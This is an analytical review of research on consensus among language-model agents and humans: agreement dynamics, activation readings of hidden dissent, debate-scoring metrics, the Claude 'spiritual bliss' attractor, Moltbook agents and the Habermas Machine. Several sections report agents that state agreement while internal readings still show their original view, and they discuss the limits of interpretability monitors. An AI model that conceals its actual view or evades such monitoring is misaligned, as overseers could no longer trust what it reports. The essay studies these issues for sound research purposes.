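*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which both sides could change their position. The researchers gave two copies of a model opposing personas and had them spend ten rounds discussing a choice between two options. In one set of scenarios, one persona prioritized a goal assigned by a manager and the other prioritized avoiding harm. Each message ended with a choice of A or B, which the researchers removed before the other agent read it, so each agent saw only the other's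 arguments.

The prompt told agents that it is natural and good to revise a view in response to a strong argument, and it told them not to repeat their earlier arguments. An agent that kept its position therefore had to find something new to say every round, which probably made switching more attractive.

The researchers describe a pair of agents as either agreeing or disagreeing. Suppose a pair that agrees has a 5% chance per turn of starting to disagree, and a pair that disagrees has a 20% chance of coming to agree. Out of 100 disagreeing pairs, 20 agree after one turn. After two turns, 19 of those 20 still agree and 16 of the other 80 have come to agree, which makes 35. After three turns, 35 × 0.95 + 65 × 0.2, or about 46, agree.

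The number levels off at 80, because then 5% of 80 pairs leave agreement each turn and 20% of the other 20 enter it, which is four pairs each way. In general, if a is the chance of leaving agreement and b the chance of entering it, the share of pairs that agree after t turns is

p(t) = b/(a + b) · [1 − (1 − a − b)ᵗ].

Here that gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.75³), or 46%, after three turns.

This is a Markov model, in which only the current state affects the next one, so a pair that has just agreed for the first time is as likely to disagree on the next turn as one that has agreed for eight turns. The consensus rate depends considerably on the stopping rule. In the example, 89% of conversations would reach consensus within ten turns if they ended at the first agreement, but only 75% would end in agreement if they all ran for ten turns.

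The model's predictions missed the actual share of agreeing pairs by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 for a constant rate. Using two previous turns instead of one reduced the error only to 6.3. So the model describes the average course of many conversations fairly well.

Agreement rates varied considerably between models. Among conversations that started in disagreement, 61% of Gemma-4-12B's also ended in disagreement, while most of Ministral-3-14B's and Qwen3.5-9B's ended in agreement. In nearly half of Ministral's conversations, both agents switched sides simultaneously at least once, which leaves a disagreeing pair still disagreeing. The agents in Berdoz and colleagues' number game could also switch at the same time and still disagree.

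### Stated agreement comes before the internal shift

Simhi and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on activations from the point where an agent commits to A or B. They labeled each example by whether the agent's choice matched the other agent's previous choice, so the classifier's score reflects agreement with the other agent rather than belief in either option.

Within a single conversation, the score was too erratic to confirm real agreement at the end. It reversed direction at 54% to 71% of turns, depending on the model and the scenarios. A series of unrelated random numbers reverses about two thirds of the time, so one agent's score over ten rounds is hard to tell from noise.

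The pattern was clearer in averages over many conversations, where the score usually rose with the share of pairs that agreed, p. The researchers describe the relationship with a power law, in which the average score is α·pᵞ + β. This law predicted new conversations better than a flat line in 11 of 15 combinations of model and scenarios. But a curve with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any smooth rise over nine turns, so the result is better evidence that the score tends to rise with agreement than that it follows this particular law.

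Just after agents switched to their partner's view, their internal scores still differed from those of agents that had agreed from the start. The difference shrank over the next three turns, so the agents stated their agreement before their scores fully reflected it. They also used more hedging phrases after switching.

These agents may have conceded first and come to hold the new view later, the process Mansuri and colleagues model. But an agent that has just switched still has its own earlier arguments for the other side in its context, unlike the agents it was compared with. The researchers trained the classifier only on turns before the first change of opinion, so its training data included no agents that had switched. Those earlier arguments may therefore account for part of the lag.

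### Comparing the two studies

*Silent Dissent* has the more specific measurement. It looks for a named premise and compares it with an unrelated one, whereas Simhi and colleagues' score shows only how closely an agent's activations resemble those of agents in agreement, not what they agree about. But Simhi and colleagues' agents exchanged real arguments, while Ni and Zou's peers repeated a single sentence. Ni and Zou's questions also had correct answers, so an agent that gave in always moved away from the truth.

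Both studies suggest that the gap between what agents say and what is measured inside them narrows over time. In Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in at every round, the internal reading for the original premise fell from 0.86 in the first round to 0.54 in the third. The agents may have gradually accepted the majority's answer, but the researchers also replaced earlier rounds with short summaries in this test, and they ran it on only one model.

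Both sets of findings are about averages. A reading of 0.24 for Gemma is strong evidence that some agents that gave in still represented their premise, but it doesn't show which ones.

### How far researchers trust these tools

Gurnee and colleagues, who built the Jacobian lens, call it "an imperfect tool". In its basic form, it shows only concepts that fit into a single token, so it might show "notice" but not "a full year's notice under clause 4".

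Another weakness of the lens is that it relies on an average over many contexts, which need not behave like any one of them (*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, 2026). Some positions in the average also contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a successor, the J++ lens, that filters these out. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

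Ni and Zou's readings are based on a concept's rank under the lens, and the meaning of a high rank is also unsettled. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compared rank with a stricter measure, which rebuilds the activations from a small number of lens directions and checks whether the concept is among them. The correlation was only 0.24.

Interpretability teams have also become more modest about what they expect to achieve. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why Google DeepMind's team turned from reverse-engineering models to solving more immediate problems. In December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change in Anthropic's team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He says that reading activations has become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The urgent work he lists includes improving,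 evaluating and deploying tools for reading activations. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) described many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks interpretability tools can show that a model is misaligned, but that failing to find a problem "tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). The same asymmetry appears in *Silent Dissent*. It is a problem for anyone who wants to confirm a consensus, because they would have to show that no hidden dissent remains.

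### What a reading would need to vouch for an agreement

A reading would first need known error rates for individual agents. Suppose it flags 80% of agents that have conceded and 10% of sincere ones, and that 20 out of 100 agents have conceded. It would flag 16 of the 20 that conceded and 8 of the 80 sincere ones, so a third of its 24 flags would be false. It would clear the other 76 agents, 4 of which have conceded.

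An error rate of 4 in 76 may be acceptable for one agent. But if such errors are independent, about 42% of groups of ten cleared agents would contain at least one that had conceded. Clearing a whole group therefore requires a much more accurate measurement than clearing one agent.

Neither study gives error rates of this kind. To estimate them, researchers need cases where they know that an agent's stated and private views differ, and these cases have to resemble the discussions they want to check. Agents under orders from a coordinator are a useful starting point, but they may not work out their own answers the way agents in a real debate usually do.

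A reading of an agent's activations should also predict what the agent does next. If the reading suggests that an agent has kept its old view, the agent should be more likely to return to that view when the others leave or it has to act alone. Changing the activations should change the agent's answer too, but so far this has worked only in the two Qwen models.

Even if researchers could measure an agent's belief perfectly, they would not know how the agent came to hold it. To find out, they would still have to rerun the conversation with the arguments or the verdicts removed.

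Reading activations also requires access to the model itself. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro is closed, Simhi and colleagues could test their two-state model on it but not their classifier. If agents from several companies negotiate, each company would have to measure its own model's activations, and the others would have to trust the results.

For now, a positive reading is most useful as a reason to ask another question. If an agent agrees that the tenant may leave while the lens keeps showing the word "notice", someone can ask the agent about the notice period before the group ends the discussion.

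## Transcripts of open-ended dialogue between models

Anyone can read what two models wrote to each other, whereas few people have the access needed to read a model's activations. For questions without an answer key, such as how society should handle AI, a transcript is often the only evidence. It is much harder to show that the conversation changed a model's view than to find passages where the view appears to change.

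### The case for dialogue over counting

Suppose a tenant wants to leave in June and the landlord wants rent until December. A vote can only choose between these positions. The tenant has a job in another city, and the landlord is afraid of an empty flat. Once they talk about these underlying interests, they may notice that the tenant could leave in June if she finds someone to take over the lease.

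Negotiators have used this distinction for decades, and it is one root of what Cox (2026), in *Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures*, calls dialogical reasoning. In dialogical reasoning, the parties work out what they mean as they talk, and either may change as a result, whereas in ordinary "monological" reasoning one reasoner applies rules to fixed premises. Like Quakers, Cox hopes for an idea that neither side brought to the dialogue, and doesn't count it as success when one side wins or both split the difference.

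It is reasonable to complain that counting votes discards people's reasons. The theory doesn't require the parties to agree, since Cox accepts ending in honest disagreement as a proper result. But it does claim that each party's position changes because of what the other said.

### Seventy-two messages about an alignment proposal

Cox tested the idea on his own proposal for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The proposal, Viral Collaborative Wisdom, draws on peace studies and treats alignment as a relationship to cultivate instead of a problem of control. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o took turns defending it as proposer and criticising it as responder. There were six pairings, each with six messages from each side, for a total of 72 messages. In every pairing, Claude also rated the exchange as monitor and summarised it in plain language as translator.

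All participants received a 4,963-word introduction to the proposal. As their instructions changed, they set out their positions in the first two turns, argued about details in the next three, and looked for common ground and remaining disagreements in the last. Cox told responders not to "sacrifice intellectual honesty for the appearance of consensus".

The responders raised serious objections. Claude asked how anyone could distinguish an AI system that had developed moral roots through dialogue from one that had learned to imitate the result. Gemini warned that a system might absorb the biases of the people it talked to. GPT-4o questioned whether consulting many stakeholders could keep up with systems that act quickly.

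By the end, responders tended to agree that involving stakeholders is valuable and that a system's behaviour is easier to check than its internal states. In one dialogue, GPT-4o defended the proposal as a full solution and Claude attacked it as fundamentally flawed. Claude then suggested a middle position, treating the proposal as a transitional framework for current and near-term systems. In another dialogue, Gemini said it was convinced. In a third, Claude still called the proposal "significantly oversold" in the last turn.

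The models also agreed on a wrong word in the proposal's name, though none had argued for it. In the pilot runs, they wrote "Cooperative" 90 times and the correct "Collaborative" 3 times. An explicit instruction fixed the error. Cox takes the episode as a sign that shared meaning has to be maintained, which seems right. It also shows how easily models can settle on the same mistake.

### Did the dialogue change anyone's position?

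The transcripts suggest that these models can discuss an unfamiliar proposal at length and that, with suitable instructions, they don't simply give in within six turns. Cox goes further and says that the dialogues deepened and transformed the participants' positions.

Cox's main figure for the deepening of the dialogue is average message length, which rose 42%, from 6,628 characters in the early phase to 9,414 in the middle one, then fell to 6,516 in the final phase. If length measured depth, the synthesis that Cox values most would be the shallowest part of the dialogue. A simpler explanation is that the middle prompts asked for detailed mechanisms, which take more space to describe.

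The prompts also account for much of the movement from criticism to partial support. Responders began as critics because Cox had asked for a "searching, fundamental critique", and in the last turn he asked them where agreement had emerged. The final prompt also asked them to evaluate what the exchange revealed about dialogue, although Cox finds it perhaps most remarkable that Claude reflected on this.

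Nobody asked the models for their views in private before or after the dialogue. Gemini may have supported the proposal from the start and criticized it because that was its role.

The evidence that different models raise different objections is also weak. Each model was the responder in only two dialogues, and Cox reports that several responders raised each of the concerns about verification, scale and bias. His abstract attributes the concern about scale to Gemini and the one about bias to GPT-4o, but the quotations in his results show the reverse.

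Claude took part in four of the six dialogues that it monitored. To check the monitor, Cox had three copies of Claude assess the same excerpt, and all three identified the same main dynamic. This suggests that Claude is consistent, but three copies of a model can share a blind spot. Cox discloses in an appendix that Claude also analysed the data and drafted sections of the paper. He also lists the "transitional framework" there among ideas that emerged from his own exchanges with Claude, which makes it harder to attribute the idea to the dialogue with GPT-4o.

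Cox presents the work as a method and doesn't claim to have validated the proposal. He points out that six turns may be too few, that he tested only one proposal on three Western model families, and that no human experts have rated the dialogues. He also noticed that the models discussed the proposal's procedures far more than its claims about what AI systems are and want. He suggests testing pairs of the same model, dialogues of 15 to 25 turns, other alignment proposals, and models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

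Pairing each model with a copy of itself would help separate its habits from its partner's influence. Questioning the participants privately before and after the dialogue would show whether any of them had changed their view. Two more runs would test the claim about causes. In one, a single model criticises and revises the proposal six times alone. If it also arrives at a transitional framework, the dialogue wasn't necessary. In the other, the models discuss a plainly bad proposal. If they partially converge on that too, their convergence is weak evidence of a proposal's merits.

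### Scoring how a discussion went

Picking out telling quotations is one way to judge a transcript. A more systematic way is to score it. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, a framework from Virginia Tech, have each agent rate its stance in every round from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A language model then scores the reasoning in each message from 0 to 1. Engagement is the average change of stance, weighted by that score:

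Engagement = 1/(A(T − 1)) · Σ q · |xₜ − xₜ₋₁|,

where A is the number of agents, T the number of rounds, x an agent's stance and q the quality of its reasoning. Responsiveness measures how often an agent moves closer to the average of the others, again weighted by q.

To measure influence, the researchers credit an agent whenever another agent moves towards the first agent's previous stance. If p is the distribution of credit among the A agents and H(p) is its entropy, influence asymmetry is 1 − H(p)/log A. It is 0 when all agents have equal influence and 1 when one agent has all of it. Balance is highest when opinions converge gradually and zero when all the convergence happens in a single round.

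Suppose agents A and B strongly agree that the tenant may leave, and C strongly disagrees. The table shows two ways C might come to agree.

| Round | A and B | C, gradually | C, at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If C's reasoning scores 0.9 each time, engagement is 0.9 × 4/6, or 0.6, in both cases, and influence asymmetry is 0.37. Balance is 0.5 when C moves gradually and 0 when it moves at once. The 0 is a useful warning if C just gave in. But C may have moved at once because it read clause 9 and saw that the clause settled the matter, in which case the balance score penalises C for understanding quickly.

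Responsiveness has a related weakness, which is that it comes close to measuring conformity. An agent counts as responsive if it moves towards the group and unresponsive if it moves away, even if it moves away after hearing a good argument. Only the reasoning score separates responsiveness from conformity. It helps somewhat, because when the researchers told agents to agree without evidence, engagement fell by 64% and responsiveness by 31%. But it can't detect a concession that comes with a well-written reason.

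To compare the scores with human judgement, Pitre and colleagues had agents debate city planning, in roles based on interviews with stakeholders in Miami, and politics, in the roles of American senators. For 60 pairs of debates on each subject, three people chose the debate with the better deliberation. The average of the process scores matched their choice 70% to 75% of the time, depending on the subject and the model. Whether the group had reached consensus matched it only 51% to 57% of the time, barely better than chance, and the verdict of a language model acting as judge matched it 56% to 63% of the time.

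So people who care about the quality of a discussion pay little attention to whether it ended in agreement. But the success of the process scores is less surprising than it looks, because annotators were instructed to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, the same qualities the scores measure.

The study also used 100 exam questions from MMLU-Pro. Process scores correlated with correct answers at 0.52 to 0.57, while consensus correlated at only 0.17 to 0.20. When most agents began with a wrong answer, debates with high process scores recovered 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores. Part of this gap comes from the scoring itself, because a group that starts out wrong can't recover unless someone switches answers, and switching raises the score. At very high process scores, accuracy levelled off or fell on several measures.

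In the political debates, members of single-model groups ended up more satisfied and less inclined to change their stance than members of mixed groups, but single-model groups also had lower balance scores. A designer who selects for satisfied agreement may therefore choose the group that examined the question least.

### Agreeing on a label

Social scientists label passages of text with short "codes" that capture their theme, and often settle their differences by discussion. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer, 2025) studied how language models do this task. Groups of two, three or five models discussed how to code 500 online comments over one to five rounds, for a total of 7,500 discussions.

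The wording of the codes generally grew more alike. With three models and the most formal prompt, overlap on a standard 0-to-1 measure averaged 0.69 in one-round discussions and 0.77 in four-round ones. The models also used fewer hedges such as "might" and more words such as "clearly".

Models could share wording just by copying each other, so the researchers also estimated how many independent directions the codes varied in. (Dots scattered through a room vary in three directions, and dots on a sheet of paper vary in two.) This number fell in groups of three and five, most sharply after the first exchange, but stayed fairly stable in pairs. The larger groups were therefore narrowing the range of meanings as well as borrowing each other's phrases. Influence was unequal, with Gemma and DeepSeek serving as reference points early on and Llama 3.3 becoming more influential later.

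Whether the narrowing is an improvement depends on what the codes are for. The researchers deliberately chose comments that human annotators disagreed on. If a comment can fairly be read as either fear or contempt, a group that settles on "fear" gets a tidier result but loses the other reading. The rise in confident language makes that loss harder for a later reader to notice.

### Where free conversations end up

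The groups labelling comments had a task that called for one answer. When models talk more freely, their conversations also tend to end in predictable ways, though not always in agreement. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model in favour and one against. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic.

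When a model debated a copy of itself, its last messages had a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend. Grok 4.1 stayed combative, while Nemotron became both forceful and agreeable and rarely rebutted anything.

Different models moved each other out of their usual regions, but some moved further than others. On a scale where 0 is a model's usual endpoint and 1 is its partner's, Claude Haiku ended at 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano at 0.67. Overall, partners ended 24% closer together than their usual endpoints. The distance shrank by 68% between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and grew slightly between Grok and Gemini Flash.

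After each turn, the agents also rated their own stance on the topic. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models drifted towards the middle from either side, and some GPT agents assigned to oppose a claim came to support it. Grok held firmly to its supportive stance even when its messages had come to resemble its partner's, which shows that agents can grow alike in style without agreeing. These results suggest that whether free conversation drifts towards agreement depends on which models are talking.

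They also affect how to read Cox's transcripts. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model (0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.12 for the next highest), and its partners began to do the same. Cox used a different set of models, but the reflection on dialogue that impressed him came from Claude, and may be due more to Claude's own tendencies than to the exchange.

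The best-known case of drift is in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Researchers connected two copies of the model and told them, for example, that they had complete freedom. In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence, then thanked each other lavishly. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, Sanskrit, emoji or silence. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

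Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said nobody had trained for it. Ko and Geiping repeat one possible explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's warmth, so a small bias compounds. Giving the models a task reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. In automated tests where Claude had a specific role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns.

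When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, thanking each other but not becoming blissful. This may be the most useful detail for anyone designing a consensus process, because two agents that must keep talking after they run out of things to say will still produce text. With this model, that text became more and more harmonious, and a reader who saw only the last ten turns could mistake the harmony for deep agreement.

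### Agents at large

All of these conversations took place in experiments. On Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit that opened in January 2026, researchers can observe agents that other people have deployed. The agents post, comment and vote in thousands of communities, while people mostly watch.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for influence in the site's first two weeks. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they compared that post with the agent's own 20 posts before the comment and 20 after it. On average, the agent's posts moved no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day. Nor did votes lead agents to write more like their own popular posts or less like their unpopular ones.

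The test would miss a good deal of persuasion because it measures the overall content of an agent's posts, and an agent could change its mind about remote work without posting about it often enough to affect that measure. But the researchers also posted 45 requests for agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one drew references to accounts or posts that existed, though the recommendations there still differed.

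Most exchanges on the site are too short for anyone to be persuaded. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. It found that 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started, whereas on Reddit the original poster takes part in roughly 30% to 40% of threads. In 85.6% of conversations, no reply received a reply. A classifier found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases, and open conflict in 0.01%.

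That last figure doesn't necessarily show harmony, because agents that don't engage with each other's claims have nothing to disagree about. Zerhoudi and colleagues trace the behaviour to the site's instructions. An agent typically fetches a checklist every 30 minutes and carries it out. When the site changed the checklist, behaviour changed at once, while general advice such as "stay on topic" had no effect until it became a step on the list. They also say that agents keep no memory between sessions, which would prevent an agent from staying persuaded from one session to the next, although Li, Li and Zhou list memory among the platform's features.

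*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found more influence. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, picked up the habits of particular communities, and objected when others broke them. Hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in the replies. These findings mostly concern how much agents post and in what tone, so agents may still rarely change their views.

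Moltbook also shows that a group can converge without its members changing. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, tracked 42 communities for 100 days. Posts grew significantly more alike in 12 communities and less alike in 8, while the site as a whole became more varied. Yet long-term members did not change how they wrote. Newcomers chose communities that already suited them, and those that fitted in remained active longer.

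If seven members of a group support a plan and three oppose it, the group becomes unanimous when those three stop coming to meetings, even though nobody has been persuaded. A transcript that records only what the group said in each round would show opinion converging, so anyone measuring agreement has to follow each member separately, including those who fall silent.

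## Studies with human participants

People are the natural comparison for groups of agents, and researchers can ask them the same questions in private. In some of the studies below, people reach a decision among themselves, without a language model. In others, a model drafts their agreement, speaks for them or is the other party to the decision.

### Two minutes to agree about abortion

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, asked two conference audiences, in Buenos Aires and Vancouver, to agree on divisive moral questions. One scenario described a couple who end a pregnancy in the 20th week, in a country where this is legal and safe. Another described researchers who delete an AI program that has asked them not to. Each person privately rated how acceptable the action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they felt. They then formed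 groups of three and had two minutes to settle on one rating, or to write an X if they couldn't. The speakers told them they had nothing to gain or lose by agreeing.

About 73% of the discussions in Buenos Aires ended in a shared rating, an estimate based on how many answers Navajas and colleagues analysed from groups that agreed and groups that didn't. This is a high rate for questions on which a third to a half of people had chosen 0 or 10. It may also surprise the people involved, since Niella and Hodges (2020), in *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, found that pairs who talked face to face agreed more often than people predicted when they only imagined such a conversation.

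Groups with similar opening ratings agreed most often. Among groups with the same gap between their highest and lowest ratings, those with a member in the middle, such as 0, 5 and 10, agreed more often than lopsided ones, such as 0, 9 and 10. Majority rule should have made agreement easier for the lopsided groups, since two of their members nearly agreed already. Groups also agreed more often when the members at the extremes were unsure and the one in the middle was confident, a "confident gray" in Navajas and colleagues' term. The middle member's opening rating had the most influence on the group's number.

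Nobody assigned people to be confident or unsure, so we can't tell whether adding a confident moderate to a group would help it agree. Part of the advantage of having a member with a middle rating may be statistical. In a control experiment, people rated the scenarios twice without any discussion, and their extreme ratings tended to move towards the middle of the scale. This alone brings ratings of 0, 5 and 10 slightly closer together than ratings of 0, 9 and 10.

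A shared 5 may be a view that all three members came to hold, or just the midpoint between two people who haven't changed their minds. In Buenos Aires, everyone rated the scenarios again in private. In groups that had agreed, the opening rating of the member at one extreme had about a third of the weight in the new rating of the member at the other extreme. In groups that had failed to agree, it had almost none. Many people who agreed had therefore changed their minds, although those who were easier to persuade were probably also more likely to agree.

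The discussions didn't make the audience as a whole more moderate. A group's average private rating moved towards the middle of the scale in 42.5% of discussions and away from it in 41.1%. In three of the four scenarios, private ratings were slightly more spread out after the discussion than before.

Other experiments find that private views follow public ones, at least in the short run. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* reports that members' private ratings of moral dilemmas were closer together after a discussion than before. In *When Group Influence Is More or Less Likely* (2019), people often matched a group's moral judgement even when it went against a widely shared norm, and generally agreed with it in private afterwards. This is also a reason for caution, because they came to agree privately whether or not the group had a good case.

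People sometimes agree to a verdict in a group but don't hold it privately afterwards. Groups of four or five judged dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would benefit more people. They approved of breaking the rule more readily together than their members did alone, both before and after the discussion.

### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of language models that mediates in writing. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Participants communicate only with the machine and never with each other, much as parties to a dispute may meet a mediator one at a time.

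The procedure has eight steps:

1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion was 65 words long.
2. A language model writes many statements that the group as a whole might accept.
3. A second model, called the reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements.
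4. A counting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements that people will see.
5. The people rank these statements themselves, and the counting rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The first model writes new statements based on the opinions, the winner and the critiques, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.
8. The people choose between the original winner and the revised one.

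The Habermas Machine combines preferences four times before the last step, twice using predicted rankings and twice using real ones. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call the hidden part a "simulated election" and report that it contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements. The machine therefore uses voting to choose the wording of an agreement, but not to settle the question itself.

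An invented example shows how much the counting rule can do. Suppose five people rank three statements about the voting age.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lower it to 16 | Try 16 in local elections | Keep it at 18 |
| 2 | Keep it at 18 | Try 16 in local elections | Lower it to 16 |
| 1 | Try 16 in local elections | Lower it to 16 | Keep it at 18 |

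Counting first choices gives a tie between lowering the age and keeping it. The Schulze method, one rule such a system can use, compares the statements in pairs. The local trial beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins, although only one person put it first. This produces a compromise without anyone changing their mind or hearing an argument. The method also prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting their supporters' votes, which matters when a model can write dozens of versions.

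The method assumes that people rank sincerely. Suppose the two who want to lower the age pretend to like the local trial least. Keeping the age at 18 now beats the trial by four votes to one, the trial still beats lowering the age, and lowering the age still beats keeping it. The Schulze method breaks this circle by comparing the weakest win in each chain of wins. The trial drops out and the other two statements tie, so the pretenders now have a chance of getting their first choice. In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues say that some participants may learn to manipulate the machine with repeated use, and they call for tests of this.

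### What 5,734 people made of it

The experiments involved 5,734 adults living in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements that the group preferred. The others read one statement from their mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

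The machine's lead over amateurs is modest. Its statements were also longer, at 126 words against 105, although people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference between the two in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

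The critiques helped. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. To check that they weren't just favouring whichever statement came last, the researchers had another set of people write critiques and then compare machine-written statements, some generated using the critiques and some without them. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

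People can endorse a statement without changing their minds, so the researchers also asked participants for their own positions before and after each session. They measured agreement in a group as the gap between the share on one side and the share on the other. If four out of five people think taxes are too high and one disagrees, the gap is 80 − 20, or 60 points. On average, the gap grew by about eight points. In a group of five, one person joining the larger side widens the gap by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to one person switching in one of every five discussions.

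In the first set, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. This is a loose standard of unanimity, because someone who "somewhat agrees" counts the same as someone who "strongly agrees". People answered individually and had no contact with the rest of their group, so they had little reason to concede. But they answered at the end of a session that lasted about an hour, and the figures don't show whether their new positions lasted.

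In a comparison where people read and rated each other's opinions instead of the machine's statements, agreement did not grow. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the machine did more than expose people to other views. That seems right, but people in the comparison could not ask questions or answer objections, so it does not show whether mediation works better than conversation. In rounds that the human mediators won, views converged about as much as they did with the machine, so the process of mediation may matter more than whether a person or a machine does it.

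The findings on minorities depend on the measure. To measure each side's weight in a statement, the researchers converted texts into lists of numbers and placed them on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so the critiques gave them more than a proportional share of the text.

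People's own positions, however, moved towards the majority overall. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The two findings are compatible because a text can include more of the minority's position while some members of the minority join the majority. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority were not significantly more likely to move that way, which is some evidence that repetition alone did not move them. The researchers never showed people the verdicts without the reasons, so they could not tell whether the reasons persuaded people or whether people would have adopted the verdicts without them.

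A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, produced similar results over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, so its members could learn only from each other's opinions as the machine presented them.

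The machine ran on Chinchilla, a model that was already old when the study appeared, yet it outperformed the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was only prompted. The machine's training on people's rankings probably explains this. Because Chinchilla was old, we can infer little from the 56% about what a current model with the same training could do.

### Is it deliberation?

Many critics accept these results but dispute what they mean. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers built the system to produce agreement and then took agreement as proof that it worked. The objection is largely fair for the statements people preferred, because the researchers trained the machine on people's endorsements. It is less fair for the changes in people's own positions, which the researchers did not train it to produce.

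Two philosophical critics question the goal itself. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, asks what happens to the nature of an agreement when an AI generates it. According to Zaghouani's summary of the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Habermas never said that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine simplifies deliberation and gives people a secondary role. People write opinions and critiques and rank texts, while a model relates one person's reasons to another's.

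In the 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues set a more modest goal of common ground, which they define as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs. A statement can include both points of agreement and points of disagreement, and people can then negotiate or vote on the remaining disagreements. In the terms of the first section, this is closer to consent than to genuine consensus. They also describe the machine's statements as proposals that people are free to reject.

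This is a good answer to the charge that the machine forces people into a single view, but not to the complaint that they never reply to each other. Tessler and colleagues accept that something may be lost. People can be more candid when they meet a mediator alone, but they don't build the trust and empathy that a face-to-face discussion can create. Tessler and colleagues say it is still an empirical question whether an agreement needs trust and empathy to last.

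They also expect problems of scale. A statement written for a thousand people to endorse may be short and bland. One solution is to divide the thousand into 100 tables of ten, find a statement for each table, merge the statements ten at a time, and then merge the ten results. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. But if two people at each table hold a view that their table's statement leaves out, the view disappears at the first step, even though 200 people share it.

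Zaghouani proposes a system to catch such omissions, but so far it is only a design. The system would link each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it, and participants could challenge a clause that misrepresents them. To check a link, the system would rewrite the clause without that contribution and test whether the clause changes. Each statement would also have to mention a conflict that the group had not resolved.

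### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

A method that works on volunteers discussing the voting age may fail when participants have more at stake. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to find common ground among three groups: Jewish Israelis, Palestinians who hold Israeli citizenship, and Palestinians living in Gaza or the West Bank. The researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Each group first held its own dialogue, and about 120 people then took part in a joint one.

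In each dialogue, people answered questions anonymously on an online platform and voted on a sample of each other's answers. A program estimated the votes they hadn't cast. Konya and colleagues then looked for answers with support in every group, mainly by ranking each answer by its support in the group that liked it least.

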